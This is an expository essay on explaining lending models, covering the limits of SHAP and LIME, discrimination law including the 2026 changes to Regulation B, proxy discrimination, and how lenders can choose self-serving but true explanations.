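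Blattner and Spiess's good results for SHAP on complex lending models seem to conflict with this, but the two studies used different datasets, models and tests. In Blattner and Spiess's tests, SHAP did best at finding features that account for a refusal, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues tested only whether an attribution predicts the effect of a change.

They propose running the model on altered cases instead. A broad claim can take many runs to check. They estimate that it would take about 20,000 runs to find out whether changing ten features by 5% could move an output by more than 1%, with a detection rate above 90%. This assumes that the output can't change too abruptly. A specific claim, such as a single counterfactual, needs only one run.

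When two inputs are strongly correlated, such as income and rent, equally accurate models that a lender could use may rank them in opposite orders by importance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no single ranking can then be faithful to each model, stable across the models, and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair of inputs. A lender with one fixed model can still rank the inputs faithfully, but it should expect the stated reasons to change when it retrains the model. It might do better to report the correlated inputs as a group.

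### High Shapley values for irrelevant inputs

Huang and Marques-Silva criticize Shapley values more directly. They call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of inputs whose values fix the output whatever the other inputs are, and irrelevant otherwise. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives cases where an irrelevant input has a nonzero Shapley value, and others where a relevant input has a value of zero. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) presents a small decision tree with four inputs, in which the only irrelevant one has the largest absolute Shapley value. These values are exact, so better sampling would not remove the problem. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant input can outrank a relevant one in yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs.

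For example, suppose a second lender gives a score of 600 to everyone without a credit history. People with a history score 660 if they pay their rent on time and 580 if they pay late, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 650. An applicant with no credit history who pays her rent late scores 600. Her lack of history alone determines her score, so paying her rent on time would not change the score or the decision.

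If the reference group contains all four kinds of applicant in equal numbers, its average score is 610.

| Order | Change when history switches | Change when rent switches |
|---|---|---|
| History first | 610 to 600: −10 | 600 to 600: 0 |
| Rent first | 590 to 600: +10 | 610 to 590: −20 |
| Average | 0 | −10 |

SHAP attributes her refusal entirely to her rent and none of it to her lack of history. Comparing her only with approved applicants, who all score 660, gives values of −20 for history and −40 for rent, so rent still ranks first. A lender that copied this ranking into a letter would be telling her that the main reason was her rent, which made no difference to her refusal.

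### Whether the methods answer different questions

Defenders of these methods can reply that each number correctly measures something. In the last example, SHAP measures how much the score changes, on average, as the applicant's values replace the reference group's in different orders, and late rent lowers the score in one of those orders. Relevance instead depends on which facts determine her own score.

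The same reply applies to some disagreements between methods. For the first made-up lender, one person might ask how many points the applicant would gain by changing one input alone, and get 60 for debt and 40 for history. Another might ask how to divide the 140-point gap between her and the approved applicants among the two inputs, and get 80 for debt and 60 for history. Both answers are correct because the questions differ. Bilodeau and colleagues also conclude that people should define the task first, and then look for a method that performs it directly.

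This is a good defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't help a lender that uses an attribution for the wrong purpose. An applicant who reads "late rent payments" will naturally think they affected her refusal, and the lender can't expect her to know about averages over orders. The defence also doesn't excuse a method that gives different answers to the same question each time someone runs it. When two methods disagree, the lender should work out what each one measures, decide which question its letter has to answer, and test that answer on the model.

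### A true explanation of a wrong decision

Suppose an explanation passes every check. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that it may still not reveal whether the decision was wrong. They call a decision epistemically correct if it follows from the person's true chance of repaying, given her features and the risk the lender accepts:

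approve if p(x) > τ, otherwise refuse

Here p(x) is the true probability and τ is the lender's threshold. The decision uses the model's estimate of p and the data the lender has on file, and either could be wrong.

People usually look for errors by comparing an explanation with common sense. For example, a counterfactual might show that someone almost identical to the applicant would have got the loan. If the two should be treated alike, one of the decisions is wrong, but it could be the other person's approval. LIME might show that asking for a larger loan would improve her chances, which suggests the model is inaccurate somewhere nearby, but its estimate for her could still be right. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even with correct intuitions, these methods establish only that there is an error in the neighbourhood of the case. The same is true of Anchors, a method that finds simple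 conditions under which the decision rarely changes.

They propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision: incorrect data that would change the outcome once corrected, relevant facts that the model didn't consider, and disagreement among equally good models. To illustrate the third, suppose a lender's own procedure could have produced any of 100 equally good models, of which 70 would refuse an applicant and 30 would approve her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. This gives the lender a good reason to review a refusal, though it doesn't prove that the refusal was a mistake.

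Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to be able to run the model on a limited number of altered inputs. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) is similarly pessimistic about detecting faulty decisions from the counterfactuals lenders now provide, and suggests letting people test a limited number of their own. An applicant with such access could also check the lender's letter herself. The judgment on CK's phone contract does not clearly entitle her to do this.

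### What a validation report should contain

Someone other than the developers should carry out the checks. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find that existing guidance on model risk requires independent validation of models, although most of it does not mention explainability by name. A useful report on an explanation method would include:

- the question that the explanation has to answer, and for whom;
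- the versions of the model and the method, with the settings, number of samples and reference group, so that someone else can reproduce the results;
- fidelity for refused applicants in particular, since a surrogate can raise its average by doing well on approvals that nobody asks about, with the number of mismatches in each group;
- the effect of changing the named features and the unnamed ones by realistic amounts, compared with features chosen at random;
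- how often the main reasons change when one repeats the explanation or alters the case slightly, and whether the model's output changes too;
- whether the explanations change when one randomises the model's weights;
- how often other suitable methods disagree, and the rule for choosing between them, which the lender should set before it sees the results;
- the results of testing a sample of finished letters on the model, because an error can creep in when the lender turns a feature into a phrase.

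How accurate an explanation method must be depends on its use. A developer looking for bugs can tolerate a method that is wrong about one case in 20, but an applicant may act on a wrong explanation for a year. Lenders should therefore test the specific claims in every letter, as well as validating the method. In the example with 10,000 applicants, the lender has both the model and the surrogate, so it can identify the 380 people for whom their outputs differ. It should not send those people an explanation based on the surrogate.

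## Showing that a decision is not discriminatory

The made-up lender could be discriminating even if it tested the explanations in all its refusal letters on its model and found them true, because a true explanation of one refusal doesn't show who else the model refuses.

The lender doesn't ask for applicants' sex. Suppose its past applicants were 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 40% of the men but only 20% of the women met both of its conditions.

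| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A = 1 and B = 1: approved | 400 | 200 |
| A = 0 and B = 1: refused | 600 | 800 |
| Approval rate | 40% | 20% |

Sex is not an input, so its attribution is zero for everyone and would stay at zero however large the gap between women and men became. All 1,400 refused applicants score 640, and each gets −100 for debt and 0 for history when compared with approved applicants. These explanations are equally accurate for both sexes, which is not always true with a surrogate. The lender sends 800 of the letters to women and 600 to men, but nobody could learn this from reading a single letter.

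The lender approves women half as often as men. Whether that is unlawful depends on why the lender uses the debt rule, what the rule achieves and which country's law applies.

### What each legal theory requires

Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic. In American lending, protected characteristics include race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. The made-up lender's formula has no term for sex, so a woman who claimed disparate treatment would need evidence that the lender chose the debt rule to exclude women.

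A disparate impact claim doesn't depend on motive. The claimant shows that a neutral practice disproportionately burdens a protected group. Under the wording that applied to American lenders until July 2026, the lender could reply that the practice met a legitimate business need. It would still lose if it could reasonably have met that need equally well with a less disparate impact.

European law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination resembles disparate treatment, but the claimant need not prove a bad motive. An employer that rejects a woman because she is pregnant discriminates directly, even if its only motive is to save money. For indirect discrimination, Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions, gives the test from a 1997 directive on sex discrimination, which requires the employer to have a legitimate objective and to pursue it by appropriate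 and necessary means.

| Theory | What the claimant has to show | How the decision-maker can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment | Worse treatment because of a protected characteristic, or of a proxy chosen for that purpose | The characteristic played no part |
| Disparate impact | A neutral practice burdens a group disproportionately | A business need that less disparate means would not meet as well |
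| Direct discrimination | Worse treatment because of a protected characteristic, whatever the motive | The characteristic played no part; the law rarely accepts a justification |
| Indirect discrimination | A neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage | A legitimate objective, pursued by appropriate and necessary means |

An attribution for a single decision may be relevant to disparate treatment or direct discrimination, because it might show that the model used sex. It is much less useful for disparate impact or indirect discrimination, which depend on a comparison between groups and on the reasons for the rule.

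### American credit rules since July 2026

From 1977, Regulation B stated that Congress had intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact, to apply to credit. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the rule that took effect on 21 July, reversed this. The bureau received about 64,500 comments on its proposal and adopted it unchanged. The bureau argues that ECOA lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on in other discrimination statutes, and that the original regulation rested entirely on congressional committee reports. The Supreme Court has never decided the question for ECOA.

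The National Consumer Law Center defends the old reading in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. It points out that Congress modelled the Act on *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact, and later amended the Act several times without rejecting the effects test. In its report, the Senate committee told courts they were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices. The committee reports are therefore good evidence of what Congress wanted, but a court that puts the text first may give the reports little weight. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's interpretation.

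Under the new official commentary, ECOA prohibits a neutral criterion only if it works as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on a protected characteristic. On that reading, the made-up lender's approval gap does not by itself violate the Act.

The law firm Cooley warns lenders in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* that other laws may still apply. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and other loans secured on a home. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation on disparate impact, but NCLC maintains that claims under the Act remain available. For car loans, credit cards and personal loans, a claimant may be able to use state law. New York's financial regulator has written to remind lenders that the state's law may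 cover disparate impact, but Mississippi has no credit discrimination statute. A gap that could be challenged in a mortgage, or in New York, could therefore be very hard to challenge in a Mississippi car loan.

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in Washington on 27 May 2026. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and the last written arguments are due on 12 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*. The National Urban League's suit, which Rouzer describes, is before a federal court in Massachusetts. Lenders must follow the revised regulation unless a court sets it aside.

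### When nobody can tell which criterion did the harm

European law dealt with opaque decisions long before machine learning. In the leading case, the Court of Justice ruled in 1989 on pay at Danfoss, a Danish company. *Handels- og Kontorfunktionaerernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening for Danfoss*, from the Czech government's office (Úřad vlády ČR), gives the facts. Danfoss added supplements to basic pay for mobility, training and length of service, among other things. A union brought a case for two female employees. It could show that the men in their wage groups earned more on average, but an individual woman could not find out why she earned less than a man doing the same work.

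The Court held that the employer has to prove its practice is not discriminatory if the pay system is "totally lacking in transparency" and a female worker shows, for a relatively large number of employees, that women earn less on average than men. Requiring her to prove more would have deprived her of any effective protection.

The employer then had to justify each of its criteria. If "mobility" meant adapting to different hours and places of work, it could disadvantage women with family duties, but the employer could justify it by showing that adaptability mattered for the employees' specific tasks. It could justify a training criterion in the same way. If "mobility" meant the quality of someone's work, the employer could not justify a system that consistently disadvantaged women, because the Court found it inconceivable that women's work was generally worse. Length of service needed no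 special justification. The Court later qualified this in *Cadman*, holding that a worker can still shift the burden if she substantiates that discrimination is likely. Lexnet's *Jurisprudence of the European Union* treats that ruling as a clarification of *Danfoss*.

Applicants judged by a model that nobody can read are in much the same position as the women at Danfoss. They may be able to see that women do worse, but not which of several hundred inputs is responsible. If a court extended the reasoning from pay to lending, the lender would have to prove that its model doesn't discriminate, and it would lose if it couldn't tell what the model relies on. But applicants would first have to show that women do worse, which is harder in lending than in pay. A union can collect the wages of people who work together, while refused borrowers don't know one another and have no access to the lender's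 approval rates.

A lender's SHAP letters don't seem to make its system transparent enough to keep the burden of proof on the applicant. A letter names the inputs that lowered one woman's score, but she would need to know how those inputs affect women in general. SHAP may be more useful to the lender once the burden has shifted, because the lender has to know which criteria it applied before it can justify them.

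### Proxies

A model that isn't given sex or race can still use information about them through proxies, which are other inputs that carry that information. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) gives postcodes, surnames and occupations as examples. It distinguishes simple proxies, which are single inputs, from complex proxies, which are sets of inputs that together reveal a characteristic such as sex or race.

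Complex proxies are particularly hard to spot from attributions. Suppose a lender's applicants fall into four equal groups. City renters and rural homeowners are all women, while city homeowners and rural renters are all men. Half of all renters and half of all city-dwellers are women, so neither housing nor location alone predicts an applicant's sex, but the two together reveal it exactly. A model could use the combination to refuse every woman, and SHAP would divide the attribution between housing and location, both of which look harmless.

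Most proxies are weaker than this and also have a legitimate use. Women make up 50% of the made-up lender's applicants and 57% of those with high debt payments. But debt payments may also predict default. If they do, their correlation with sex doesn't make the rule unjustified, since income and almost everything else a lender might reasonably consider are also correlated with sex. One would have to measure how much each input helps to predict repayment among women and among men separately. An input that predicts repayment only because it separates the sexes won't help to predict it within either group.

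*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) proposes a method for identifying unjustified proxies in single decisions. The method looks for inputs that are enough to determine the decision and compares people of equal "aptitude", a quality relevant to the task and independent of group membership. The paper demonstrates it on examples from the German credit data. The result is reliable only if the background knowledge is, because someone must first decide which man and which woman are equally creditworthy, and the parties often disagree about that.

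### Where explanations help

Explanations are good at revealing when a model uses an input it shouldn't. LIME, for example, showed that the newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Host". If applicants' first names or the language of their phones keep appearing in a lender's explanations, the lender should first find out why. An applicant who receives such a reason has grounds for a complaint, but not yet proof of discrimination.

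They can also trace a gap to its source, provided that the lender adds up attributions across each group. Take all past applicants as the reference group, with their average score of 670. Each approved applicant then has a value of +70 for debt, each refused one has −30, and history gets zero because everyone has at least two years of it. The averages are:

women: 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × (−30) = −10

men: 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × (−30) = +10

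The 20-point difference equals the whole gap between the men's average score of 680 and the women's of 660, so the entire gap comes from debt. In a model with hundreds of inputs, the lender could use this calculation to choose which few to examine first, though it would need to know each applicant's sex. The calculation explains a gap in scores rather than in approvals, so the lender should confirm the result by changing or removing the suspect input and counting approvals again. It would still have to establish whether debt payments above 40% of income make default more likely.

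Explanations that show no sign of discrimination are much weaker evidence than explanations that suggest it, especially since a lender can build a model whose explanations hide what it uses.

### Whether people correct unfair decisions

Many organisations show explanations to the employees who make the final decision, hoping they will notice and overrule unfair recommendations. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested this on 600 people recruited online. Each participant read 14 short biographies, each with a model's recommendation, and judged whether the person described was a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same recommendations, including six errors in which the model mistook three female professors for teachers and three male teachers for professors.

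One group saw no explanation, a second saw LIME explanations that highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "research", and a third saw LIME explanations that highlighted words associated with gender, such as "husband". The highlights came from two real models that made the same predictions for these biographies. Both were logistic regressions, chosen so that the explanations would be faithful.

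Explanations did not make people more accurate. They were right 59.5% of the time without explanations, 56.9% with explanations that showed job-related words and 58.0% with ones that showed gendered words, and the differences were not statistically significant. Always following the model would have made them right 57% of the time. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that people who saw gendered words overrode the model 4.5 percentage points more often than those who saw job-related words, but they were no better at identifying the recommendations that should be overridden.

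The effect on fairness depended on which words people saw. Without explanations, they mistook 41.3% of the female professors for teachers and 21.9% of the male professors, a gap of 19.3 points before rounding. Gendered words halved the gap to 9.7 points, partly because people made more mistakes about men, while job-related words widened it. Participants rated the model's fairness at 2.54 out of 5 when they saw gendered words and 3.53 when they saw job-related ones, although it had made the same recommendations about the same people. They were judging the model's vocabulary rather than its treatment of women, which they could have worked out only by keeping count.

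*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) also found that explanations helped people detect bias when a model used a protected characteristic openly, but not when it used a proxy. Explanations also tended to make people agree more with biased models. Telling people about the bias, or about the proxy's connection with the protected characteristic, helped when the model used a proxy.

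More information can even make an unfair model look better. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts that every Black man will fail the bar exam and that everyone else will pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, slightly less often than a model that predicts everyone will pass (94.8%). They showed eight of its predictions to 83 people, split into three groups. The first group saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note about who had developed the model. The second also saw accuracy statistics, and the third also saw charts of the candidate's characteristics and profiles of similar candidates. The information was all correct but not much use for judging the model's fairness.

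People with the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also trusted it more than the group with the least information did. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either of the other groups. Nobody in any group fully worked out what the model was doing. These results are a good reason not to treat a long and accurate dossier as evidence of fairness. They don't count against SHAP, because Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature attributions, which would have exposed this model at once.

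Explanations that address bias directly have done better. *Explaining Models* (2019), an earlier experiment, found that statements such as "if he had been white, the model would have predicted that he would not reoffend" were the most effective at exposing a feature's unfair effect. They worked only for people who already thought using race was unfair.

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) had 48 non-experts make parole decisions alone, with a model's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the model's ethnic bias. People showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias with the chart than when deciding alone. But their decisions were only marginally fairer than with the recommendations and no chart, and those recommendations had been deliberately balanced between groups. The bias figures in the charts were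 randomly generated, so the experiment suggests that a warning makes people more careful, but doesn't show whether they would correct a real model's particular bias.

### Outcomes and errors by group

The most direct evidence of a gap is a count of outcomes. Demographic parity means equal approval rates for all groups, and the made-up lender is 20 points short of it. The count is easy and requires no access to the model, but it doesn't account for who would have repaid. As Daish and colleagues explain, where groups really differ in how often they would repay, a lender could equalise approval rates simply by approving unqualified people from one group. The count also leaves out people who never applied because they expected a refusal.

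Error rates take qualifications into account. Equal opportunity requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in each group. Equalised odds adds the same requirement for people who would default. Suppose someone could know what all 2,000 applicants would do with a loan:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 500 | 400 |
| Would repay, and approved | 360 (72%) | 180 (45%) |
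| Would default | 500 | 600 |
| Would default, but approved | 40 (8%) | 20 (3.3%) |
| Approved borrowers who repay | 90% | 90% |

The lender could truthfully announce that the men and women it lends to are equally reliable. Yet it turns away 55% of the women who would have repaid and only 28% of the men. The approval rate combines these figures:

approval rate = b × T + (1 − b) × F

Here b is the share of the group that would repay, T is the approval rate among those people, and F is the approval rate among those who would default. If the lender applied the men's rates of 72% and 8% to the women, it would approve 0.4 × 72% + 0.6 × 8% = 33.6% of them. Divided this way, 6.4 points of the 20-point gap come from the difference in repayment, and the other 13.6 come from the lender treating equally reliable men and women differently. The formula also implies that a lender usually cannot satisfy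 both equalised odds and demographic parity if b differs between groups.

Nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid, so the lender has to estimate most of the table. It can use records from other lenders who accepted the same people, or approve a small random sample of those it would normally refuse. Repayment also isn't a neutral measure, because a borrower who was charged more for an earlier loan was more likely to fall behind on it.

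### Matched tests and less discriminatory models

The most natural test for disparate treatment is a matched test, which changes only the protected characteristic and checks whether the decision changes. If a loan officer refuses a file under a woman's name and approves an identical one under a man's, the applicant's sex is very likely the reason. The test would not detect the disparity at the made-up lender, because its model has no input for sex. None of the 2,000 decisions would change, and women would still be approved half as often as men. The test is more informative for systems that read free text, such as language models that screen job applications, where a name or pronoun may reveal the applicant's sex.

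Even then, someone must decide what else to change. Daish and colleagues assigned each criminal record to four people, a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman, and drew their names and ages at random from the corresponding group. One record belonged to people aged 39, 24, 54 and 31. A difference between any two of them might be due to age, so only averages over many records are informative. Giving all four the same age would make the comparison cleaner, but it would hide any disadvantage a group faces because its members tend to be older or younger.

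If a gap exists and the lender defends it as a business need, the next step is to look for a model that meets the need with a smaller gap. Suppose the made-up lender tests replacing its 40% debt limit with a check on whether applicants have paid their rent or mortgage on time for the past year. It would approve 340 men and 260 women, and 90% of them would still repay. The lender would make the same number of loans at the same risk, with a gap of 8 points instead of 20. It would then struggle to argue that it needs the debt limit.

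*Now You See Me Now You Don't* mentions two ways to automate the search. Adversarial debiasing trains the model alongside a second model that predicts the protected characteristic from the first one's output, and penalises the first when those predictions are accurate. Post-processing adjusts the outputs of a trained model. This can create a legal problem, since giving women a lower pass mark than men would itself be disparate treatment.

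A search also can't prove that no better model exists. The best of many candidates may have a small gap only by chance, so the lender should test it again on new applicants. Statistics can't determine how much accuracy a lender should give up for a smaller gap, but the lender's choice is easier to defend if it sets the limit before it sees the candidates. In the United States, the new Regulation B has removed one reason to search, though that reason remains for mortgages and in states that recognise disparate impact.

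### Getting the sensitive data

All these methods, except matched tests on made-up files, require the lender to know which group each applicant belongs to. American mortgage lenders collect this information, but Regulation B generally prohibits other lenders from asking applicants about race or sex. These other lenders often estimate race from surnames and addresses, which are two of the proxies they are meant to guard against. The estimates can reveal a large gap between groups, but they can misstate its size and are wrong about many individuals.

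In Europe the obstacle is the GDPR, which tightly restricts the use of "special categories" of data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so a European lender could calculate the approval rates in the example on an ordinary legal basis. To calculate them by ethnicity, it would need a specific exception. The AI Omnibus added one to the AI Act as Article 4a, which extends an earlier permission for suppliers of high-risk systems. In exceptional cases, organisations may now process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. They must also restrict who can see the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

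Article 4a permits the processing, but a lender that wants to compare approval rates by ethnicity still has to ask applicants for their ethnicity. Those who most fear discrimination may be the least willing to answer.

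## Explanations given by a party with an interest in the outcome

A refused applicant who wants to challenge the made-up lender's decision may have no evidence except the lender's own letter. The lender's debt rule accounts for the whole gap between men's and women's scores, so the lender might prefer to tell her that her short credit history was the main reason. It could say this without lying, because credit history ranks first when SHAP compares her with all past applicants.

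Bordt and colleagues argue that conflicts of interest like this one make post-hoc explanations unsuitable for meeting a legal duty to explain. Their argument has four premises:

1. The explainer and the recipient often have opposed interests.
2. Many explanations fit the same decision of a complex model, and none of them is uniquely correct.
3. The explainer chooses which one to give, because it picks the method, the settings and any reference group.
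4. The recipient cannot check that choice.

If all four are true, the lender can give whichever explanation is hardest to contest, and the applicant won't know. This is still a problem if explanation methods disagree because they answer different questions, as some defenders argue, since the lender also chooses the question.

### Opposed and shared interests

Bordt and colleagues accept post-hoc explanations in what they call cooperative settings, where everyone wants the same thing. Their examples are debugging a model, scientific research and, to a degree, medical diagnosis. A company that sells software for detecting skin cancer wants to give doctors the most helpful explanation it can, so having several to choose from is an advantage. Raidl, Bordt and colleagues (2022) point out in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a summary for general readers, that the programmer, the doctor and the patient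 all want to find the cancer early. The explanation can still be wrong about the world. If the data include patients' ages but not whether they smoke, it may give age as the cause of a disease that smoking caused.

The same organisation can be in both kinds of setting. The lender's developers have no reason to mislead themselves when they use SHAP to look for bugs in their own model, but the lender has a reason to prefer some answers to others when it uses SHAP to explain a decision in writing to someone who might sue.

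A lender's interests partly align with those of an applicant it has rejected. The lender makes money from borrowers who repay, so it gains if she learns how to qualify and comes back, but it gains nothing by helping her prove discrimination. The premise that their interests are opposed is therefore more convincing when she wants to contest the decision than when she wants recourse.

Bordt and colleagues also note that people who expect to keep explaining themselves to each other have a reason to be truthful, because a false explanation would make others trust them less later. A refused applicant usually gets one letter and never deals with the lender again. But the lender sends thousands of letters, and it would have to be more careful if a consumer group collected and compared them.

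### How much choice the explainer has

Bordt and colleagues ran experiments on small public datasets to show how far an explanation depends on the explainer's choices. In one experiment, a model used 12 facts about a person to predict whether the person earned more than $50,000. They explained a single prediction with LIME, two versions of SHAP and a method that derives attributions from counterfactuals. One version of SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the person's age, whereas the counterfactual method attributed the largest share to capital gains. On the German credit dataset, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person.

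The choice of model also affects the explanation. In one experiment, two kinds of model trained on the records of diabetes patients agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction for the same patient differently depending on which model had made it. In another, two models of the German credit data had accuracies of 76% and 74%, but for a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for the other. A lender could justify using either model by its accuracy, and its choice would affect which reasons it could give.

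Another experiment compared a model that classified breast tumours with 96% accuracy with one trained on random labels. The two models' SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart. Someone who sees only the explanation may therefore be unable to tell whether the model has learned anything, let alone whether the explainer chose fairly.

These experiments mostly illustrate what can happen in individual cases, so they don't show how often a lender could find an explanation that suits it. Sometimes it couldn't find one. For example, the made-up lender can't hide its debt rule from the 1,400 people it refused earlier by changing the reference group, because their credit history gets a value of zero whichever past applicants it compares them with. A lender with hundreds of overlapping inputs would have far more explanations to choose from.

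*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, by Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, examines how an explainer might use this freedom. They ran several programs that generate counterfactual explanations on one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset. One program changed only the applicant's other investments, and another changed only whether the applicant had a bank account. Some methods also give different answers each time they are run, so an explainer could rerun one until it got an explanation it liked, and that explanation would still be technically correct.

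An explainer might use its explanations to hide discrimination, avoid blame, promote its beliefs or make money. For example, a recruiter could tell a rejected candidate that knowing the programming language Python would have got him an interview, and show him an advertisement for a Python course. A lender could give advice that is easy to follow to the people it wants as customers, and impractical advice to everyone else. Comparing approval rates wouldn't reveal this discrimination if the model itself treated both groups alike. Goethals and colleagues present these as scenarios, not as things that companies are known to have done. They also cite researchers who have built discriminatory models for which LIME and SHAP produce harmless-looking explanations.

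### True reasons for almost any decision

*How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision* (Zhou and Joachims, 2023) tested how often a decision-maker acting in bad faith could find a reason that the recipient would be able to verify. The study used public records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida whom COMPAS, a commercial tool, had assessed for their risk of reoffending. To justify a decision, the decision-maker could cite up to three facts about the defendant, such as the current charge and the number of earlier convictions, but not race, sex or age. The decision-maker then had to claim that people with those characteristics were significantly more or less likely to reoffend than defendants in general.

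Zhou and Joachims searched 4,937 of the records for every claim of this kind that passed a standard statistical test. They then tried to use these claims to justify decisions about the other 1,235 people. For 850 of them, or 69%, they could justify either decision. This is possible because everyone belongs to many groups, and the decision-maker can mention whichever one supports the decision it prefers. For example, a defendant's earlier convictions may put him in a group that reoffends more than average, while the current charge puts him in one that reoffends less.

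They did this for four decision systems, one of which simply ranked defendants by race.

| How the system decides | Decisions with a supporting justification | Average share of people fitting a justification who got the same decision | The same share if justifications can mention race |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS's own predictions | 91.6% | 67% | 69% |
| By race | 88.3% | 62% | 92% |
| Correctly every time | 91.7% | 67% | 68% |
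| At random | 83.5% | 50% | 50% |

A defendant who saw only the justification for the decision in his own case would have almost no chance of recognising the racist system, which could produce justifications for 88.3% of its decisions. Someone who collected all the justifications would notice that they often fitted people who had received the opposite decision. But this happened with every system, partly because simple justifications always have exceptions, and Zhou and Joachims found no obvious threshold that would separate the racist system from the others.

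The difference became clear only when justifications could mention race, as an outside auditor might allow. The share for the racist system then rose from 62% to 92%, while the shares for the other systems hardly changed. An auditor could run this comparison from the records and the decisions, without any explanation from the decision-maker.

These justifications are true statements about past defendants, but unlike the usual post-hoc explanations, they needn't have anything to do with how the system reached its decision. A lender that used them would break the American rule that reasons must describe the factors it actually scored, and the European duty to explain the procedure it actually applied. The applicant would have trouble finding out, though, because every reason she checked against public data would be true.

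### What explanations do to trust and appeals

Explanations can also benefit the explainer by making people less inclined to object. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a 2026 press release from UCD Smurfit School, reports a study of 859 UK adults by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. Participants were asked to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some were told how the AI worked, some were told how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received no explanation.

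On a seven-point scale, people's confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and their emotional trust in it rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 if they learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 if they learned how it had reached its recommendation. If the scale ran from 1 to 7, people given either explanation still leaned slightly towards appealing on average.

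The participants had nothing at stake, and what they said they would do about an imaginary ruling may not match what they would do about a real one. A bigger limitation is that these results only compare people who received an explanation with people who didn't. Testing whether the added trust was deserved would have required making some of the rulings or explanations wrong and checking whether people trusted those less. If explanations discourage appeals against right and wrong rulings alike, more of the wrong ones will stand.

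The researchers found that feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. An explanation that a court or lender picked to protect itself could make people feel just as respected. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia report a similar effect on perceived fairness. People in their experiments thought AI judges were less fair than human ones, but making the AI's decisions more interpretable narrowed the gap.

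The style of an explanation can also affect people's willingness to accept a decision. According to Dong-Ilbo's *AI 설명 많고 복잡하면 수용도 낮고 거부감 높아* (2026), a Korean newspaper report, researchers at Macquarie and Monash universities in Australia studied how 1,107 delivery riders responded to different explanations of a fine imposed by AI. Riders accepted the decision more readily if the explanation told them how they could have avoided the fine, or if it gave specific details of their own late delivery. Combining the two made them more resistant, which the researchers attributed to information overload.

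The newspaper advises companies to tailor their explanations so that workers will find them acceptable. A company could follow this advice without intending to deceive anyone and still choose explanations for their acceptability rather than their usefulness. Someone who wants recourse usually needs both her own figures and the change that would have altered the decision, the combination the riders liked least. A lender that kept whichever letters produced the fewest complaints might therefore drop the most useful ones.

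### Safeguards against selective explanation

Four safeguards could make selective explanation harder, but each deals with only part of the argument.

| Safeguard | Premise it removes or weakens | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the method in advance | The explainer's free choice in each case | Its choice of model, and the recipient's inability to check |
| Giving an auditor access to the model and data | The inability to check | Many explanations that fit, none uniquely correct |
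| Keeping records from the time of the decision | Free choice after a complaint, and part of the inability to check | Free choice on the day of the decision |
| Penalties for false reasons | Opposed interests, as far as lying is concerned | The incentive to select among true reasons |

Fixing the method works best if someone other than the lender does it. A lender that fixes its own method can first try several on past applicants and keep the one that produces the most convenient letters. Goethals and colleagues want governments to agree on which method suits which situation and to give the people affected a say. Until then, they would require explainers to disclose their method and settings, though they admit this would remove only some of the explainers' freedom. The lender would also still choose its model. If two models were equally accurate, an outsider would find it hard to object to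 the lender's choice because of the explanations it leads to.

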